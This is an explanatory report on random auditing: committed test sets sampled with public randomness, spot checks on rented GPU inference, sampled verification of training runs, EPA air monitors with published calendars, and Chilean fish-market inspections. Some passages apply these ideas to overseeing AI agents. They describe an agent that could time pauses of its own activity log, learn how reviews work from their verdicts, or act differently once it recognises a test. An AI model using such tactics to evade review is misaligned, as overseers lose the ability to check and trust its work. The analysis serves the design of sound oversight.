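An audit that opens 10% of the items finds at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but if only one item is bad, it finds that item just 10% of the time. These rates barely change with the size of the set. If the share of bad items is fixed instead of their number, the chance of finding one depends mainly on how many items the auditor opens. When 1% of a large set is bad, an auditor who opens about 460 items will find a bad one 99% of the time, whether the set holds ten thousand items or ten million.

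Per-item mode suits a holder who registers items one at a time, but it can select too few. Suppose half of 100 items are bad and the sampling rate is 1%. Batch mode opens exactly one item and finds a bad one 50% of the time. Per-item mode finds one 39.5% of the time, because in 37% of draws it selects nothing.

An auditor who knows which items are likely to have problems can give those items a higher chance of selection. NIST outlines this for financial audits of government officials, using an example from the operators of Chile's randomness beacon. Each official's chance of selection is proportional to a risk score based on private details such as salary. The organisers commit to these details before the draw, then prove that they calculated the scores correctly without revealing the details.

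### Hidden attempts and abandoned draws

The institute could cheat by grinding. It could register several lists of the same questions, each with fresh salts, and publish only the receipt whose sample contains no bad ones. Each list gets its own sample, even from the same drand value, because the list's hash is part of the seed. If one attempt exposes the institute with probability $P$, then with $g$ attempts it escapes with probability

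$$1 - P^g.$$

With ten bad questions among the 1,000, five hidden attempts raise the chance of escape from 0.35 to 0.88. With fifty bad questions, they raise it only from 0.0045 to 0.022, so grinding helps a cheat most when the fraud is small. Grinding can also make the penalty needed for deterrence impractically large. At a 10% sampling rate, a penalty of nine times the gain is enough to deter someone from hiding one bad item. If that person can make five hidden attempts, the penalty has to be 99,999 times the gain.

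Karamuk and colleagues address this problem with a naming rule. Before the audit, the institute and the auditor agree on a name that combines the institute's public key, a title and a number. A server registers only one list under each name, and the auditor accepts a list only if every required server has issued a receipt for it. If one of those servers is honest, at most one list can qualify. The rule does not help an auditor who accepts any name or key, because anyone can create new keys at will. Their planned deployment is a video benchmark shared by several institutions, each of which joins by invitation and has one identity.

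The institute could still abandon a draw. It learns the sample as soon as drand publishes the value, before the auditor has seen any receipt. If the sample looks bad, the institute can say that a server failed to respond, then start again under a new name. This excuse is believable because real submissions fail. Even when the team's program set the round number by its own clock, 14 of 140 trials failed to complete at one or more of the three servers. All 14 failures occurred with artificial delays of 2.5 to 3 seconds between the servers.

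The auditor therefore asks every required server directly which lists it holds under the agreed name. If any server holds a list signed by the institute, that list is the one audited, and the institute fails unless it can produce a full set of receipts and the selected questions. The institute may use a new name only if every server answers and none has a list under the old one. Under this rule, even an honest institute fails if its list reaches some servers but not all. Drawing the sample from a later drand round would leave more time for delivery and make such failures rarer.

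### Election dice and the items nobody listed

Election officials used this order of events long before AI auditors did. In Colorado's audits, described earlier, the counties hand in their ballot lists and the public then rolls dice for the seed. Karamuk and colleagues describe batch mode as the same procedure with a beacon in place of the dice. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has a similar procedure from 2004 for picking committee members. The organisers first publish the pool of candidates, then take the seed from public random events they announced in advance.

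Dice need no cryptography, and everyone in the room can see them land, but people who were not there have to trust the witnesses. With drand, anyone can check the signature years later. A beacon is also faster. NoCherry's sample appears three to six seconds after the institute signs its list, while Colorado's counties wait three days between handing in their files and the dice roll.

A random sample, whether drawn with dice or a beacon, cannot show whether the list was complete, because it cannot include items that somebody left off. Election officials address this with a separate compliance audit of whether the paper trail is intact. A test set is harder to check because the institute writes all the questions itself. It could commit to 1,000 good questions and score models on different ones. To rule this out, an auditor needs outside evidence that links the published scores to the committed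 questions.

Repeated audits also use up a private test set. If each audit reveals an independently drawn random 10% of the questions, ten audits will reveal about 65% of them. NoCherry has not yet been used in production, and its tests ran on three servers in one place, so they did not measure the delays and clock errors of a real network.

### Random checks on paid AI work

Unlike a fixed test set, a service that runs AI models keeps producing new answers while auditors examine it. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose a network in which owners of idle graphics cards run models for paying strangers. An owner could save money by running a smaller model than the customer ordered. The customer might not notice, because checking an answer takes about as much computing as producing it.

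Before each job, the service that hands out the work signs a record of the model, the price and a future round of public randomness. The owner returns the answer, and both parties sign a receipt and enter it in a public log. The random value appears only after the deadline for logging. An auditor reruns the job if

$$\frac{\text{Hash}(\text{receipt} \,\|\, \text{random value})}{2^{256}} < p,$$

where $p$ is the published audit rate. Anyone can repeat this calculation for every receipt, so the service cannot secretly spare some owners or single out others.

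Very few audits are enough, because the network holds each payment for a week and an owner who is caught loses all of it. Let $r$ be the payment per job, $\lambda$ the number of jobs a day, $W$ the number of days the network holds the money, and $d$ the chance that an audit recognises cheating. Cheating on one job gains at most $r$ and puts $r\lambda W$ at risk, so it does not pay if

$$p\,d\,r\lambda W \ge r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p\lambda \ge \frac{1}{dW}.$$

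The left side of the second inequality is the number of audits per owner per day, and the right side does not depend on how busy the owner is. With a 90% detection rate and a safety factor of two, the right side is about 0.32 audits a day, or one job in 6,300 for an owner who does 2,000 jobs a day. The network audits new owners heavily at first because they have no earnings to lose yet. A new owner who does 2,000 jobs a day would go through about 21 audits before building up a full week's earnings.

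These rates deter an owner who wants to save on electricity, but they rarely catch any single act of cheating. Someone who stood to gain more than a week's pay from falsifying one important answer would almost certainly get away with it. Lin and Zhang recognise that the incentives change when an owner can profit in other ways, such as by selling customers' prompts, so they send only non-sensitive jobs to outside machines.

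False alarms also limit these audits, because honest runs of the same model on different hardware can give different answers. An honest owner who is wrongly flagged loses the same week's earnings as a cheat. Lin and Zhang show that if honest owners will tolerate losing at most 1% of their income this way, the false-alarm rate must be no more than 1% of the detection rate. With 90% detection, audits may wrongly flag at most 0.9% of honest jobs. If they flag 1%, no audit rate can both deter cheats and keep honest owners. Holding payments for longer does not help, because it increases the loss from a false alarm as much as the loss from being caught.

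BeeNet, an early network of this kind, already uses signed receipts and a seven-day wait for payment. Its operator still runs the audits, and Lin and Zhang plan to introduce selection by a later public value at a future stage. They sent the network 16 requests with settings that should give repeatable answers, and the answers from each model matched word for word. All the requests ran on the same type of graphics card, so the test does not measure how often audits would raise false alarms across different machines.

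### A lottery that chooses the questions

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes an audit that generates its questions after the random draw, whereas NoCherry selects from questions already written. A model owner wants to prove a claim such as "fewer than 2% of this model's answers are harmful". The owner and the auditors first fix the model, the rule for judging answers and a program that turns random numbers into test questions. A future lottery result or beacon value then supplies the random numbers. Nobody can leak the questions before the draw because they don't exist yet, and anyone can regenerate them later by running the program on the same numbers.

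The audit needs enough questions to measure the model accurately. To check $k$ claims at once, with probability at most $\delta$ that the questions turn out unrepresentative, it needs

$$m \ge \frac{8\ln(2k/\delta)}{g^2}$$

questions. Here $g$ is the gap between the largest error in the claim that the audit should accept and the smallest error that it must catch. If $g$ is 5 percentage points and $\delta$ is 1%, one claim takes about 17,000 questions and ten claims take about 24,000.

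The owner does this work once, and each auditor repeats only a small part of it. In the simplest version, the owner lists the judgement on every answer and the auditor rechecks a random sample. To make the list support a false claim, the owner must misreport at least $g/4$ of the judgements, which is 1.25% in this example. About 370 random checks would find at least one misreported judgement 99% of the time. The auditor must choose the checks afresh and keep them secret until the owner has handed over the list. The public value cannot also be used to choose the checks, because the owner has already seen it.

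Couteau and colleagues like lotteries as a source of randomness because anyone who could steer one would normally have a more profitable use for that ability. Eddie Tipton, for example, used his code to win a jackpot. But someone in his position could also have told a model owner the audit questions in advance, so the incentive to win the lottery instead makes cheating on an audit less likely but doesn't rule it out.

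The result applies only to questions that the program generates, which may differ from what real users ask. Even a small mismatch can allow large errors for minority groups. If the probability of any event differs by at most 2 percentage points between generated and real questions, a rate measured across all questions can be off by at most 2 points. For a group that accounts for 10% of the generated questions, Couteau and colleagues' formula allows an error of up to 50 points. The method also assumes that the model stays fixed. An owner who could change it after the draw might train it on the audit questions.

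### Sampling the records of a training run

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would need to know what developers had trained. Several proposals have developers keep records of each training run and let inspectors check random parts. In Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), chips save snapshots of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The chips must take these snapshots at random times, because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just before each one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests picking random pairs of neighbouring snapshots and repeating the training between them. It warns that a dishonest developer might join records of different jobs, or submit "training" code that merely writes in the expected weights.

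Repeating the training also exposes trade secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would have the developer give the full record to a data centre that both sides trust. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed using zero-knowledge proofs instead. Such a proof convinces an inspector that a calculation is correct without revealing the data in it. Their scheme works as follows:

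1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its data, starting weights and training procedure. The inspector commits to a secret seed.
2. At every training step, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results and links them in a chain. A device on the network cables separately hashes the traffic between machines, so that the developer cannot invent a consistent record of a run that never took place.
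3. The inspector signs the end of the chain to freeze it and only then reveals the seed, which determines the steps and values to check.
4. The developer reruns those steps and proves that they match the record. If it cannot produce something in the sample, the inspector rejects the record and does not draw again.

Suppose the developer falsified 1% of the steps and the inspector checks 1,000. The chance that every check misses is

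$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.000043,$$

or about 4 in 100,000. But if only one step in a million is false, the same 1,000 checks find it just 0.1% of the time. A developer who wants to exceed a limit on training has to hide far more than one step. If it secretly used ten times the declared data, about nine in ten checks would fail, so two checks would expose it 99% of the time.

The inspector's seed exists throughout the run, perhaps for months, and a developer who stole it would know which steps had to be genuine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also describe a version that divides the run into short windows and can take each window's sample from a public beacon after the window closes. This removes the need for a secret seed and reduces storage, which is substantial because each saved step of a model with 405 billion weights takes about 810 gigabytes.

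The sampling calculation is sound, but nobody has built the system around it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen unsolved problems and estimate that a working prototype would take about three years. They expect the scheme to add 2–10% to the cost of training. The riskiest problem is proving the step that calculates how to adjust the weights, using the same arithmetic as the chips. As of June 2026, nobody had done this even for a model with a million weights. The scheme covers only one common type of model and does not cover the reinforcement learning that often follows the main training run.

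Faulty chips are a further difficulty. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run of this size suffers between 100 and 1,000 undetected hardware errors, and a single error looks the same as tampering. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that false alarms would soon destroy an agreement between rival states if inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation. But a state that can blame mismatches on malfunctions has less reason to fear being caught. Cankaya wants the states to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches and reach a verdict.

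In Cankaya's design, devices on a data centre's cables hash all the traffic, the operator keeps the original data, and inspectors can ask for random parts of it at any later time. Inspectors can also examine old records with new software, which adds unpredictability beyond the random draw. An operator with something to hide would have to conceal it from programs that nobody had written yet, for as long as the data remained in storage.

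### Who is under audit

All of these designs check people and organisations. NoCherry checks the holder of a test set, Lin and Zhang's network checks the owners of graphics cards, and the proposals for training records check developers, operators and states. Couteau and colleagues come closest to checking an AI system, since their audit measures a model's behaviour, but they expect the model's owner to be the one who cheats. Their lottery keeps the model from memorising the questions in advance, but it cannot prevent a model from behaving differently once it recognises a test. The only AI agents with a role of their own are those that Cankaya suggests inspectors use to screen the sampled records.

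An overseer could adapt NoCherry to an AI agent's finished work. For example, the agent would commit to a list of 1,000 changes to a program, and the overseer would then draw 100 of them to review. Some of NoCherry's weak points would be easier to fix than in an audit of a company. The overseer could give the agent its only signing key, which would prevent new attempts under other identities. The overseer could also log every change, out of the agent's reach, so that the agent could not leave any off the list.

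Deterrence would be harder, because an agent may have nothing to lose that compares to a card owner's week of pay. The overseer would then have to rely on detection alone, and a random review of 100 changes out of 1,000 misses a single harmful change nine times out of ten.

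## US air monitors with a published schedule

A factory is still running when somebody measures the air, so it can pollute less that day, unlike an agent that has already handed over its files. For more than twenty years, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the dates when many air monitors would run. Researchers have since compared the air on those dates with the air on other days.

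### One calendar for the whole country

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets limits for outdoor pollution, and state and local agencies measure whether their areas meet them. The main limit for fine particles (those no wider than 2.5 micrometres) is now a three-year average of 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Factories in an area that exceeds a limit face stricter permits and costlier emission controls, and the state can lose federal highway money. A regional council estimated in 2017 that exceeding the limits could cost San Antonio up to $36 billion. The agencies that run the monitors therefore answer to governments that want low readings.

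Many monitors draw air through a filter, which a technician must collect and a laboratory must weigh. To reduce this work, the EPA lets some of them run only every third, sixth or twelfth day, on a single national calendar. A six-day cycle falls on each day of the week once every 42 days, so it doesn't over-represent weekdays or weekends. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), the EPA chose fixed dates over random ones to save the states money. The share of fine-particle sites that ran intermittently fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% (193 sites) in 2023.

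Monitoring on a fixed cycle gives a fair average only if polluters ignore the schedule. Suppose monitors run every sixth day, and a city's factories cut pollution by 12% on those days only. The recorded average falls by 12%, but the true average falls by only 2%. If the factories didn't know the dates, they would have to cut pollution by 12% every day to expect the same recorded drop.

### Satellite readings for the days between

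To find out whether this was happening, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite to measure the air, including on days when the monitors were off. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and estimates the particles in the air from the sunlight they block. Its readings are cruder than a filter's because each covers a square ten kilometres across and the whole depth of the atmosphere, at one moment of the day. But they are equally crude on monitored and unmonitored days, so this should not create a difference between the two.

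Zou examined 1,193 sites with monitors on the six-day cycle, using readings from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution levels were similar across the five unmonitored days.

Few natural or work cycles repeat every six days, so it is hard to think of an innocent explanation. Zou also checked for the pattern where nobody had a reason to act on the calendar. It was absent around sites that measured the air every day, and around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit.

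Another test comes from 490 monitoring sites that closed. The gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days averaged 2.1% while they operated and disappeared after they closed, although the monitoring schedule continued elsewhere. Pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and changed little on the others. This suggests that people had been holding pollution down on monitored days without making up for it later in the week.

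They seem to have done so mainly when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, then 15 micrograms. The gap exceeded 7% after those months and was close to zero after a clean month. The largest gaps clustered in parts of California, Montana, southern Texas and the Midwest. Counties with many jobs in mining or wood products were more likely to have a large gap. Wood plants run at about 60% of capacity, so they can move production between days more easily than a power station that operates around the clock.

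At sites that measured every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from chance. More frequent checks may therefore help even when everyone knows the dates, perhaps because cutting production one day in three costs too much. However, a gap did appear at three-day sites far from any daily monitor.

Zou doubts that factories coordinated this by themselves, because they could not readily see the previous month's readings. Local governments could, and when they expect bad air, many issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. In records of 6,232 warnings from 2004 to 2013, a warning was about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. That is roughly one extra warning per thousand monitored days, far too few to explain the national gap, but it does suggest that some officials considered the monitoring schedule when deciding whether to issue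 a warning.

### The inspector general's check

The EPA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, followed up Zou's work with newer data. Its staff used a model that estimates fine particles for each square kilometre from satellite readings, weather and ground monitors. They compared the estimates at 1,187 monitoring sites between 2014 and 2020 on days when the monitors were on with those on days when they were off. Estimated pollution was about 4% higher when daily monitors were off and about 9% higher when monitors that run every third day were off. The result for monitors that run every sixth day was inconclusive.

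They then tested 877 sites one by one, using data from 2016 to 2020:

| Type of site | Sites tested | Worse air when off | Worse air when on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent | 423 | 151 (35.7%) | 17 |
| Daily | 609 | 22 (3.6%) | 24 |

Some sites changed type during the period, so they appear in both rows. The daily sites were split almost evenly between the two directions, as they might be if unrelated events caused the differences, while a large majority of the intermittent sites differed in the same direction.

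Air was worse at 173 sites when their monitors were off. Correcting for the difference would move 31 of them (18%) out of compliance with the current limit. The EPA Office of Inspector General cautions that its results do not indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site.

The analysis also did not exclude wildfire smoke, which the EPA normally leaves out when it judges compliance. Because intermittent sites share a calendar, a few days of heavy smoke between monitoring dates could raise the "off" average at many of them at once, so the 151 sites are not independent pieces of evidence. At one California site, pollution averaged 13.5 micrograms higher when the monitor was off, a difference larger than the annual limit, and smoke seems a more likely cause than factory schedules.

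Zou found a clear gap on the six-day cycle and almost none on the three-day cycle, where the inspector general's staff found a large one. The two studies covered different years and used different measurements. Zou's comparison is cleaner because it sorts days by the calendar alone and its satellite readings are independent of the ground monitors. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the inspector general's findings, but it did not share those analyses.

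### Polluting on the off days, or switching off on the bad days

Daily monitors have no scheduled days off, so a published schedule cannot explain why the air was worse when they were off. They stop for repairs, maintenance or lack of staff, and the agency that runs them often decides when. Agencies can therefore hide pollution by stopping a monitor when they expect bad air, just as polluters can hide it by adjusting their emissions when they know a monitor will run.

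The evidence for the first is mostly statistical, like Zou's. Industry representatives told the EPA that plants would not profit from planning production around the monitors. However, the inspector general's staff describe a company that received readings from Texas regulators every five minutes in 2017. A national news organisation reported allegations that the company used them to adjust its emissions and lower the readings at a nearby monitor. Oklahoma regulators stopped sending a similar feed to the company's plant there after receiving the same kind of allegation. A polluter with live readings can react during the measurement, so even randomising the monitoring schedule would not stop it.

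Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, studied the second kind of behaviour. They began with a monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City. In September 2013, officials closed two of three lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment fault, and the monitor had stopped three days before the lanes closed.

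Because one breakdown is weak evidence, Mu and colleagues examined the monitor's record over seven years. It normally delivered 88% of its scheduled readings, but 28 percentage points fewer on days with a pollution alert. They ran the same test on 1,359 monitors across the country, comparing missing readings on alert days with those on randomly chosen dates. After correcting for the false positives expected from so many tests, they found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Monitors in counties that had failed the air standards were 64% more likely to be suspicious than others in the same state.

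The rules make this possible because they usually allow a monitor to miss a quarter of its scheduled readings. Suppose that in each 91-day quarter an area has 22 bad days at 20 micrograms and 69 good days at 8. Its true average is 10.9, above the limit of 9. If the monitor is off on all the bad days, it still takes 76% of its scheduled readings, and the recorded average is 8.

When Mu and colleagues showed EPA officials their results, the officials suggested that agencies might be servicing monitors to prepare them for high-pollution days. Mu and colleagues thought this did not fit the data, since the monitors then missed the pollution peaks. The EPA's own preliminary analysis in 2022 found no tendency across the network for monitors to miss more readings on high-pollution days, though 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites did.

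Checking individual records would rarely show whether an agency had timed its gaps to avoid recording high pollution. Agencies enter a code to explain each missing reading, and EPA auditors verify only a few. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's agency, they examined about 20 data points. The inspector general's staff estimate that the agency enters about 446,000 for fine particles alone over the three years such an audit covers, including about 3,000 codes for missing readings. Even if the auditors sampled at random, every code they checked could be truthful, because the maintenance may really have taken place. Detecting a pattern in the choice of days requires comparing many gaps with an independent record of the air. An overseer would face the same difficulty with an AI agent that could decide when to pause its own activity log for maintenance.

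### Keeping the calendar secret

In December 2024, while the inspector general's staff were still investigating, the EPA stopped publishing the calendar. It now gives the dates to state, local and tribal agencies and others with a "need to know". Its *Sampling Schedule Calendar* web page still offers the calendars for 2015 to 2024, but readers must ask a regional contact for those from 2025 onwards.

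This makes the dates harder to find without making them unpredictable. A six-day cycle has only six possible starting points, and anyone who learns one date can work out the rest. If 61 days were instead picked at random from a year, there would be about $10^{70}$ possible schedules, and knowing one date would be almost no help in predicting the next.

| How the regulator sets the dates | Who can know them in advance | What one leaked date reveals |
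|---|---|---|
| Regular cycle, published | Everyone | Nothing new |
| Regular cycle, withheld | Agencies and laboratories | All the other dates |
| Random dates, drawn once a year | Agencies and laboratories | Almost nothing |
| Random dates, drawn the day before | Nobody until then | Almost nothing |

The sampling interval is still public. Local agencies must publish their monitoring plans for 30 days of public review each year, as Sac Metro Air District's *2026 Annual Network Plan* (2026) explains, and San Joaquin Valley Air Pollution Control District's *2026 Air Monitoring Network Plan* (2026) includes a table of how often its monitors sample. People can also learn a regular pattern from experience, as fish sellers did in a trial in Chile. Even so, withholding the calendar may deter a plant manager who would check a web page but do no more than that. But local governments still receive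 the dates and may have been timing their warnings to match.

Zou considered random dates and saw practical problems. If the EPA drew them at short notice, agencies would struggle to organise the visits and laboratory work. If it drew them in January, agencies could plan ahead, but the whole list might reach local polluters. A compromise would be to draw one random day in each block of six. But a polluter who noticed the monitor running would know that the rest of the block, on average two and a half days, would be unmonitored. Von Stengel found the same weakness in inspections that an inspectee can count. The EPA could avoid it by making a separate draw for every day, but the workload would then be uneven.

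Continuous monitors record every hour, so they don't need a calendar. They cost more to buy, but the inspector general's staff put their running cost at about $22,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for a filter monitor. The switch to continuous monitors is not complete, and in June 2026 the audit office of the US Congress was still pressing the EPA for a plan to modernise the network (GAO, 2026). Completing the switch would not solve the second problem, because the monitors that Mu and colleagues tested were already supposed to run continuously.

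The inspector general also recommended that the EPA regularly screen satellite or modelled data for sites where the air is worse when the monitors are off. That could expose both kinds of behaviour, regardless of who knows the dates. The EPA promised a tool for fine particles by 30 January 2026. In *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?*, a Federal News Network interview that month, an official from the inspector general's office could not say whether the EPA was using such methods yet. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) does not list the recommendation among those still unfinished on 31 March, which suggests that the EPA has completed the tool. The EPA said it would extend the screening to other pollutants "as needed". Its 2022 analysis had already found 36 ozone sites with more missing readings on days with bad air.

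## A randomised trial of fish-market inspections in Chile

Nobody had assigned the dates in the published schedule for US air monitors as an experiment, so researchers could only infer from satellite readings how people responded to it. In Chile in 2015, two economists ran such an experiment with the national fisheries service, randomly assigning fish markets to inspections on regular or irregular days. The economists also varied how often inspectors came, and sent their own shoppers to find out what the inspectors had missed. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports the results.

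### A month without hake

Chileans on low and middle incomes eat more Pacific hake than any other fish. Small-scale fishermen catch about four times their legal quota, and the species is now critically threatened. Hake breed in September, so the government bans catching and selling them that month. The fishermen are hard to police because they work at night from hundreds of scattered villages. The fisheries service, Sernapesca, therefore chose to inspect the stalls where people buy the fish.

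Most of these stalls are in open-air markets. A group of vendors moves between neighbourhoods on a set weekly schedule, for example one market on Sundays and Wednesdays and another on Tuesdays and Fridays. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak call such a group a circuit, and mapped 106 circuits with 280 markets in central Chile, outside Santiago. If inspectors always visit the same market on the same day, vendors can sell hake at the circuit's other markets without being caught.

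The trial randomly assigned 83 circuits to be inspected and 23 to receive no inspections. Inspectors were scheduled to visit 39 of the 83 at consistent times, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at 9 a.m., and the other 44 on days that changed from week to week. A separate draw assigned 49 circuits to one visit a week and 34 to two. On each visit, two officials searched every fish stall. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings. The inspectors did not know that they were part of an experiment.

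In some municipalities, again chosen at random, Sernapesca also sent out letters, flyers and posters asking people not to buy hake in September. This let the researchers compare inspections with an appeal to customers.

### What the shoppers could buy

To measure illegal sales, the researchers trained 29 mystery shoppers, mostly women between 40 and 50, the markets' typical customers. The shoppers asked for hake even when they saw none, and recorded whether they could buy it. They made about 900 visits to stalls that September without knowing which markets were under inspection. The researchers never told Sernapesca which vendors had offered them hake.

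The shoppers found that vendors avoided fines in two ways. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it on request. Others laid it on ice and said it was frozen fish from August. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors for it. Many vendors admitted to the shoppers that their "frozen" hake was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake. Inspectors found illegal hake at 11% of the stalls they searched, about a third of the shoppers' rate.

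Inspections without the publicity campaign reduced the chance that a stall openly sold fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.2. When the researchers counted hidden and frozen hake as well, the reduction was 13.0 points with a standard error of 8.9, which could be due to chance. The overall figure combines schedules that performed very differently:

| Treatment | Change in the chance that a stall sold any hake (points) | Approximate 95% range | Cost per hake saved |
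|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable visits | −19.2 | −38 to −1 | $4.51 |
| Predictable visits | −6.0 | −22 to +10 | $13.11 |
| Less frequent visits | −16.2 | −34 to +1 | $4.13 |
| More frequent visits | −7.0 | −26 to +12 | $17.79 |
| Publicity campaign only | −13.1 | −28 to +1 | $4.98 |

If predictability made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the first two rows would arise by chance less than 4% of the time. Sernapesca spent about 10% more on unpredictable visits, for which it had to keep inspectors on call, but they still cost less per fish saved.

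The inspectors did not follow the plan closely and missed 31% of the circuits due for inspection entirely. Circuits on the unpredictable schedule averaged 2.7 visits on 1.7 weekdays, and those on the predictable schedule averaged 2.4 visits on 1.3 weekdays. The trial therefore compared two fairly similar patterns of visits, and a fully random schedule might have done better still.

The size of the effects is also uncertain because sales of hake fell by 36 points even in the comparison markets, and stalls in the inspected markets had been about nine points more likely to sell hake before the inspections began. That difference could be due to chance, but it meant that sales in the inspected markets had further to fall.

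### Selling where nobody had looked

Each visit made vendors less likely to sell hake, but later visits had less effect than earlier ones, especially on the predictable schedule. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think vendors worked out which of their markets the inspectors ignored and kept selling there.

Their records support this. Among circuits with the same number of visits, each additional market the inspectors had covered lowered the chance of a sale by about nine points in the second half of the month. In circuits with more than two markets, individual groups of vendors also shifted their sales towards weekdays when no inspector came, by about 29 points compared with the first half of the month (standard error 14).

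However, Sernapesca chose which markets to visit within each circuit. In the first half of the month, vendors had sold more hake in the markets that got visits than in those that didn't. Some of the later shift may therefore be a return to normal, and Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak treat this evidence as only suggestive.

### More visits and more practice

The result for frequency surprised the researchers more. Circuits on the more frequent schedule received about 4.1 visits on average, three times as many as the others, yet their vendors seem to have reduced sales less. The two groups behaved alike at the start of the month and diverged towards the end.

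Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak write that frequent inspection "backfired", but the statistical evidence for this is weak. If frequency made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance 28% of the time, and the data are also consistent with frequent visits having worked somewhat better. Some vendors closed their stalls during the ban, and when the researchers counted those stalls as selling no hake, the gap narrowed from nine points to less than six. The trial gives a reason to doubt that the extra visits were worth their cost, but it does not establish that they did harm.

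The evidence is better for the proposed cause, that vendors learned from the visits how to avoid fines. In inspected circuits, 7.2% of vendors sold "frozen" hake and 3.2% hid the hake they sold. In uninspected markets more than ten kilometres from an inspected one, nobody did either. In closer uninspected markets, about 4% did, perhaps because vendors had heard about the inspections. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold hake were hiding or freezing it, and after a fourth visit almost all of them were.

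That share would have risen even without any learning if the vendors who sold openly had stopped selling hake. But the proportion of all stalls that hid or froze hake rose too. When the shoppers returned six months later, when the ban was not in force, they found no hidden fish.

Vendors who faced only the publicity campaign didn't hide or freeze their hake, since neither would persuade a customer who had decided not to buy it. The government expanded the campaign the following year, reasoning that vendors might find further ways around inspections, however well it scheduled them.

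### A belief that rises and a skill that grows

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak describe this learning with a model. Each day a vendor chooses between selling hake openly, selling it in hiding and not selling it. The vendor does not know how often inspectors come, so estimates it from experience:

$$\text{believed chance of a visit} = \frac{a + \text{visits seen}}{a + b + \text{days passed}}.$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ stand for what the vendor expected beforehand. With $a = 1$ and $b = 9$, the vendor starts out as if one visit had occurred in ten earlier days. After 20 more days with three visits, the believed chance is

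$$\frac{1+3}{1+9+20} = \frac{4}{30} \approx 0.13.$$

Suppose a day's hake sales bring a gain of 10 and the fine is 100. Selling openly now has an expected fine of 13.3, more than the gain, so the vendor stops. But if the vendor can avoid half the fines by hiding the fish, at a cost of 2 in lost custom and trouble, the sum becomes

$$10 - (0.133 \times 100 \times 0.5) - 2 \approx 1.3.$$

Hidden sales are still profitable, so the inspections have changed how the vendor sells hake without stopping the sales.

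A fourth visit within the same 20 days raises the believed chance to 5/30, or about 0.17. If the vendor's skill stayed the same, hiding would no longer pay. But the vendor has also watched one more search. If that raises the share of fines avoided from 50% to 60%, the expected profit is again 1.3. If the vendor learns more than that, the extra visit makes selling more attractive.

Fewer visits are not always better. In the researchers' simulations, frequent inspections reduced sales faster at first, did worse from about the 12th period to the 24th, and then did better again, because vendors eventually run out of tricks to learn and only the true rate of visits matters. A one-month ban may end during the middle stage. Since the model can fit either result for frequency, the trial was not a demanding test of it. The researchers also had not registered their tests of the learning model in advance.

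Deniz Okat argued in 2016 that an auditor can deter fraud better by auditing less often, because each audit gives a cheat a chance to study the auditor's methods. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) cited this argument in an earlier version of *Slippery Fish* and set out to test it.

Random timing keeps vendors from knowing when inspectors will come, but each visit still teaches them how inspectors search. Fixing that takes a better search rather than a better schedule. In the example with three visits, hiding is profitable only if it avoids more than 40% of fines. At 40%, the vendor would still expect to pay 8 in fines, and adding the cost of 2 would cancel the gain of 10. Opening every cooler and fining people for frozen hake might have reduced the share of fines avoided to below 40%.

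An AI agent that learns the verdict on each review of its work gets the same kind of practice as the vendors got from inspections. The vendors never noticed the mystery shoppers, so they learned nothing from them. An overseer could likewise review copies of an agent's finished work without telling the agent which ones. But a check that never has consequences cannot deter the agent, and once the overseer acts on a finding, the agent may learn something about how its work is reviewed.

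### When announcing the check works better

Unpredictability has another drawback when inspectors are few. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares school examinations with the policing of speeding drivers. Suppose police can patrol five miles of a 100-mile road, speeding on any mile is worth 10 to a driver, and the fine is 100. If the police keep the patrolled miles secret, the chance of a fine on each mile is 5%. The expected fine is then 5, less than the 10 a driver gains, so everybody speeds everywhere. If the police announce where they are, drivers slow down on those five miles.

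With 20 patrolled miles, secrecy works better. The expected fine on every mile is 20, so drivers obey the limit along the whole road, whereas an announcement would protect only the 20 patrolled miles. Random checks spread deterrence over everything they might cover, but they fail if the expected penalty in each place is too small to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule. Lazear therefore recommends telling students who find learning difficult what the test will cover.

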